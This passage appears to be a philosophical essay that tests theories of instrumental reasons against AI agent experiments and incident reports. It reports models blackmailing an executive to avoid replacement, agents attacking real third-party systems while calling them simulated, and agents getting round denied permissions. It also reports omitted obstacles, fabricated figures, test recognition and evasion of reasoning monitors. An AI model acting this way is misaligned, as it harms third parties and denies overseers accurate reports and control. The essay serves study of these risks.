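If we read Olson's account of instrumental reasons as a description of how agents behave, it yields the testable prediction that an agent moved only by one desire and its beliefs about efficient means will harm people whenever that works best. The agent will not change its behavior on learning that there are victims, unless this changes the chance of success. The agent in the hospital case fits this description by stipulation. Present AI agents are mostly language models with access to tools such as email or a web browser. Developers train them to complete tasks and also to avoid harm, so we need experiments to find out how well the description fits them.

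### The blackmail experiments of 2025

The best-known early test is *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Its researchers gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and access to email at fictional companies. In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. It could try to stop the replacement by threatening to expose him. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) summarises the general finding that, under enough pressure, leading models chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or to keep themselves running.

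Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then used it anyway. Telling the models not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals, so the high rates support the simple description less than they seem to. The scenario resembles the hospital case after the supplier has sold out, and it doesn't show what a model does when a harmless means is available and only slightly less effective. The effect of the instruction also counts against the description, because an agent that cared only about its goal would have ignored the instruction unless disobeying threatened the goal.

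### Work tasks with a safe route

More recent tests are closer to ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tests, the models used email, messaging, sales and other workplace software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. Other tests began just after something had stopped the model from proceeding.

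| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Caused an unintended outcome in a workplace task, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Did so when it had a written policy on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or a denied permission | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked off-limits systems during a very hard security exercise | 55.4% | 0% |

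The written policy helped Sol mainly by reducing unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. This suggests Sol often caused harm because it did not stop to ask, rather than because it had compared the means and found the harmful one more effective. Every one of these tasks had a safe route, so a model whose only goal was to finish would generally not have needed a harmful one.

The security exercise is a better test of the simple description. OpenAI picked the hardest problems from a set of hacking challenges and placed a second copy of each answer in the systems that ran the test, where the model was not supposed to look. Astra solved only 1.3% of the problems legitimately, but it never attacked those systems. An agent that wanted only the answer would probably have tried. OpenAI did not train Astra on this test, but it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions when training on other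 tasks. Astra seems to have acquired a fairly general aversion to such means, which a desire-based theorist can count as a second desire.

That aversion has limits. When OpenAI simulated how Astra would handle more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. OpenAI attributes most such misconduct to eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

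In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the company's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that resemble agents' real work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks but more often left out obstacles when reporting on their work. In an example from Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex*, a model did not mention that the file it was supposed to edit was missing. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reduced these omissions. Such an omission may harm nobody directly, but an operator who doesn't know that the agent met an obstacle has no reason to ask how the agent got past it.

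AI agents also use improper means in routine work outside such tests. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that had to look up a company's earnings and found other people's access credentials, which it used without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up and attributed them to the source the user had asked for. OpenAI warned that the reported incidents were individual cases and did not show how often such behavior occurs.

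### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

The most detailed evidence about how AI agents treat a harmful means comes from four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed three of them in July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and at first described them as closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models. In September, Anthropic added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and withdrew that explanation.

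In each case, a model was doing a security exercise in which it had to break into a fictional target's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and the internet was reachable. The instructions also did not say which systems the exercise covered.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target, copied its users' data and deleted an account. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, broke into unrelated systems nearby, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made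 its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command did not work. It then broke into a third party's machine, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that everything it saw was part of a simulation. At one point it noted that a website's defences looked like those of the real internet, and that publishing the software there would be wrong if the site were real. One step later it decided that the site was probably simulated. When outside security scanners installed its software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise. To check whether the evidence had been unclear, Anthropic showed each piece separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described incoming evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps.

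Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they were doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could hurt someone. The company found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise.

"Desire plus efficient means" describes the second fault quite well but not the first, because it treats an agent's beliefs as independent of its desires. In the Mythos 5 incident, the agent's drive to finish the exercise seems to have helped convince it that nobody real was involved. If so, an aversion to harming people is not enough to protect them, since an agent may persuade itself that there are no people to harm.

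### What made the models stop

Anthropic tested what would have changed the models' choices by returning to points in the records of the incidents, altering what the model had just seen, and letting it continue. If a model was sensitive to harm, evidence that its target was real should have made it less likely to attack.

Stronger evidence that the target was real made almost no difference to whether Mythos 5 published the software. With that evidence, the share of runs in which the model wrote, shortly before committing to publishing, that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

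The model stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder about the limits of the exercise was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three more steps since reading it. Anthropic describes this as momentum. An expected-utility maximiser would have no such momentum, because the value of continuing does not depend on how recently it read a rule.

Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It already accepted that the company was real, and further proof did not change its conduct. A notice that it had no permission to use the system cut its rate of acting against the company from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all the remaining cases consisted of reading pages. An explicit prohibition from the operator stopped this behavior completely.

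This looks more like respect for a rule than concern about injury. A soldier who holds fire because nobody has given the order may not care about the people on the other side. An experimenter could separate the two in the hospital case by telling the agent that its operator had authorised the raid, and then varying the number of patients at risk.

Being allowed to quit also changed the research model's behavior. When Anthropic told it that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, the model gave up in every run that started from the point where it had just lost its target. An agent can be just as coherent if it gives up its end as if it takes the means, and these results, like the failed command in the Opus 4.6 incident, suggest that it is worth giving agents that option in practice.

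The models' statements about what they would do did not reliably predict what they did. When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, the research model said no in 225 of 300 replies. In 210 of those 225, it still continued the task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing its plan. When Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

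Mythos 5's written reasoning could mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about half of the model's actions when it could see only the actions, but about 1% when it could also read the reasoning, from which it had concluded that nothing in the situation was real.

None of these experiments can show that a model had a normative reason to stop. Parfit and Olson would disagree about whether it had one even if they agreed on all the results.

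The experiments are more relevant to Williams's view that someone's reasons depend on where sound deliberation from their existing motivations would lead. Opus 4.7 at first maintained in 75% of replies that it had permission to attack the company. When the researchers asked who had given that permission, and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission, so very little deliberation was enough. A clear prohibition also stopped the model from acting, so the lack of permission could move it, even if its concessions only gave the questioners the answer they seemed to want. If an AI agent can have reasons at all, Opus 4.7 probably had one to stop even on Williams's demanding account, though this reason concerned permission and may have had nothing to do with harm.

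### What developers ask of their models

Developers have begun to write down which means their models may use. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 has a short list of absolute prohibitions, which restrict Claude's own actions rather than giving it goals to promote. It leaves most other matters to Claude's judgement. It also says that when a long task runs into an obstacle, such as a failed test or a denied permission, Claude should avoid reasoning its way towards cheating, and should be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard does not apply. According to the constitution, reporting that it cannot see a way to do the task is much better than getting round a safeguard.

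Mythos 5 did almost exactly what this passage warns against. A rule against motivated reasoning is hard to enforce just by writing it down, because a model that has reasoned its way to the wrong conclusion will also conclude that it followed the rule.

Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the code ranks above the operator's policies, and those policies above the user's instructions. Neither operators nor users can override the code's absolute constraints or its requirements for human control. Models must stay within their authorised scope and respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the code and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

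Under Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI, a model should fail a task rather than break a rule to finish it, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* adds that models are to consider any violation of the code a failure.

A valuable enough service can outweigh a penalty for harm, but it can't outweigh a rule that counts any violation as failure. Under such a rule, if the code forbids the raid, the raid has no chance of success. Buying from the supplier still has an 80% chance, so ordinary means-end reasoning leads the agent to buy. Once the supplier has sold out, the agent has no way to succeed and should report that it can't complete the task.

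For harms outside the absolute constraints, the draft's approach is closer to weighing. According to Help Net Security, a model's response should be proportionate to how likely and how severe a harm is, considering factors such as its scale and whether it can be reversed. This avoids forbidding every action that carries a tiny risk, but it again allows a large benefit to outweigh a harm.

In Olson's terms, both documents only add rules to a role. They can still change models' conduct a great deal if training makes models follow them, as OpenAI's written policy on asking users changed Sol's conduct.

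### When a model suspects a test

Most of these figures come from tests, and models often recognise that they are being tested. In the 2025 blackmail experiments, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether its situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test.

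An agent can therefore do little harm in tests and much more in real use. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 90% of its test runs, and that it harms someone in 1% of those runs and in 40% of the rest. Its measured rate of harm will be 4.9%. If it hardly ever suspects a test in real use, its rate there will be close to 40%.

A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also raise the measured rate of harm. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. An agent that attacks a fictional company, believing it to be fictional, has harmed nobody and may have shown no disregard for anyone. The program that ran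 the simulation was also actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

Mythos 5 also called its surroundings simulated when it was attacking real systems, so such remarks are not a good reason to dismiss the results. GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Transformer, the institute noted that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, which might mean that it would act differently in the real world. The institute added that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated just before overstepping their limits. Transformer also reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra was so aware of being evaluated.

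Researchers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic, or by starting from records of real work, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks. They can also read a model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but this is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz infers that later versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. If that happens, a model could spare the patients in every test because it cares about them, because it follows a rule, or because it has recognised the test.
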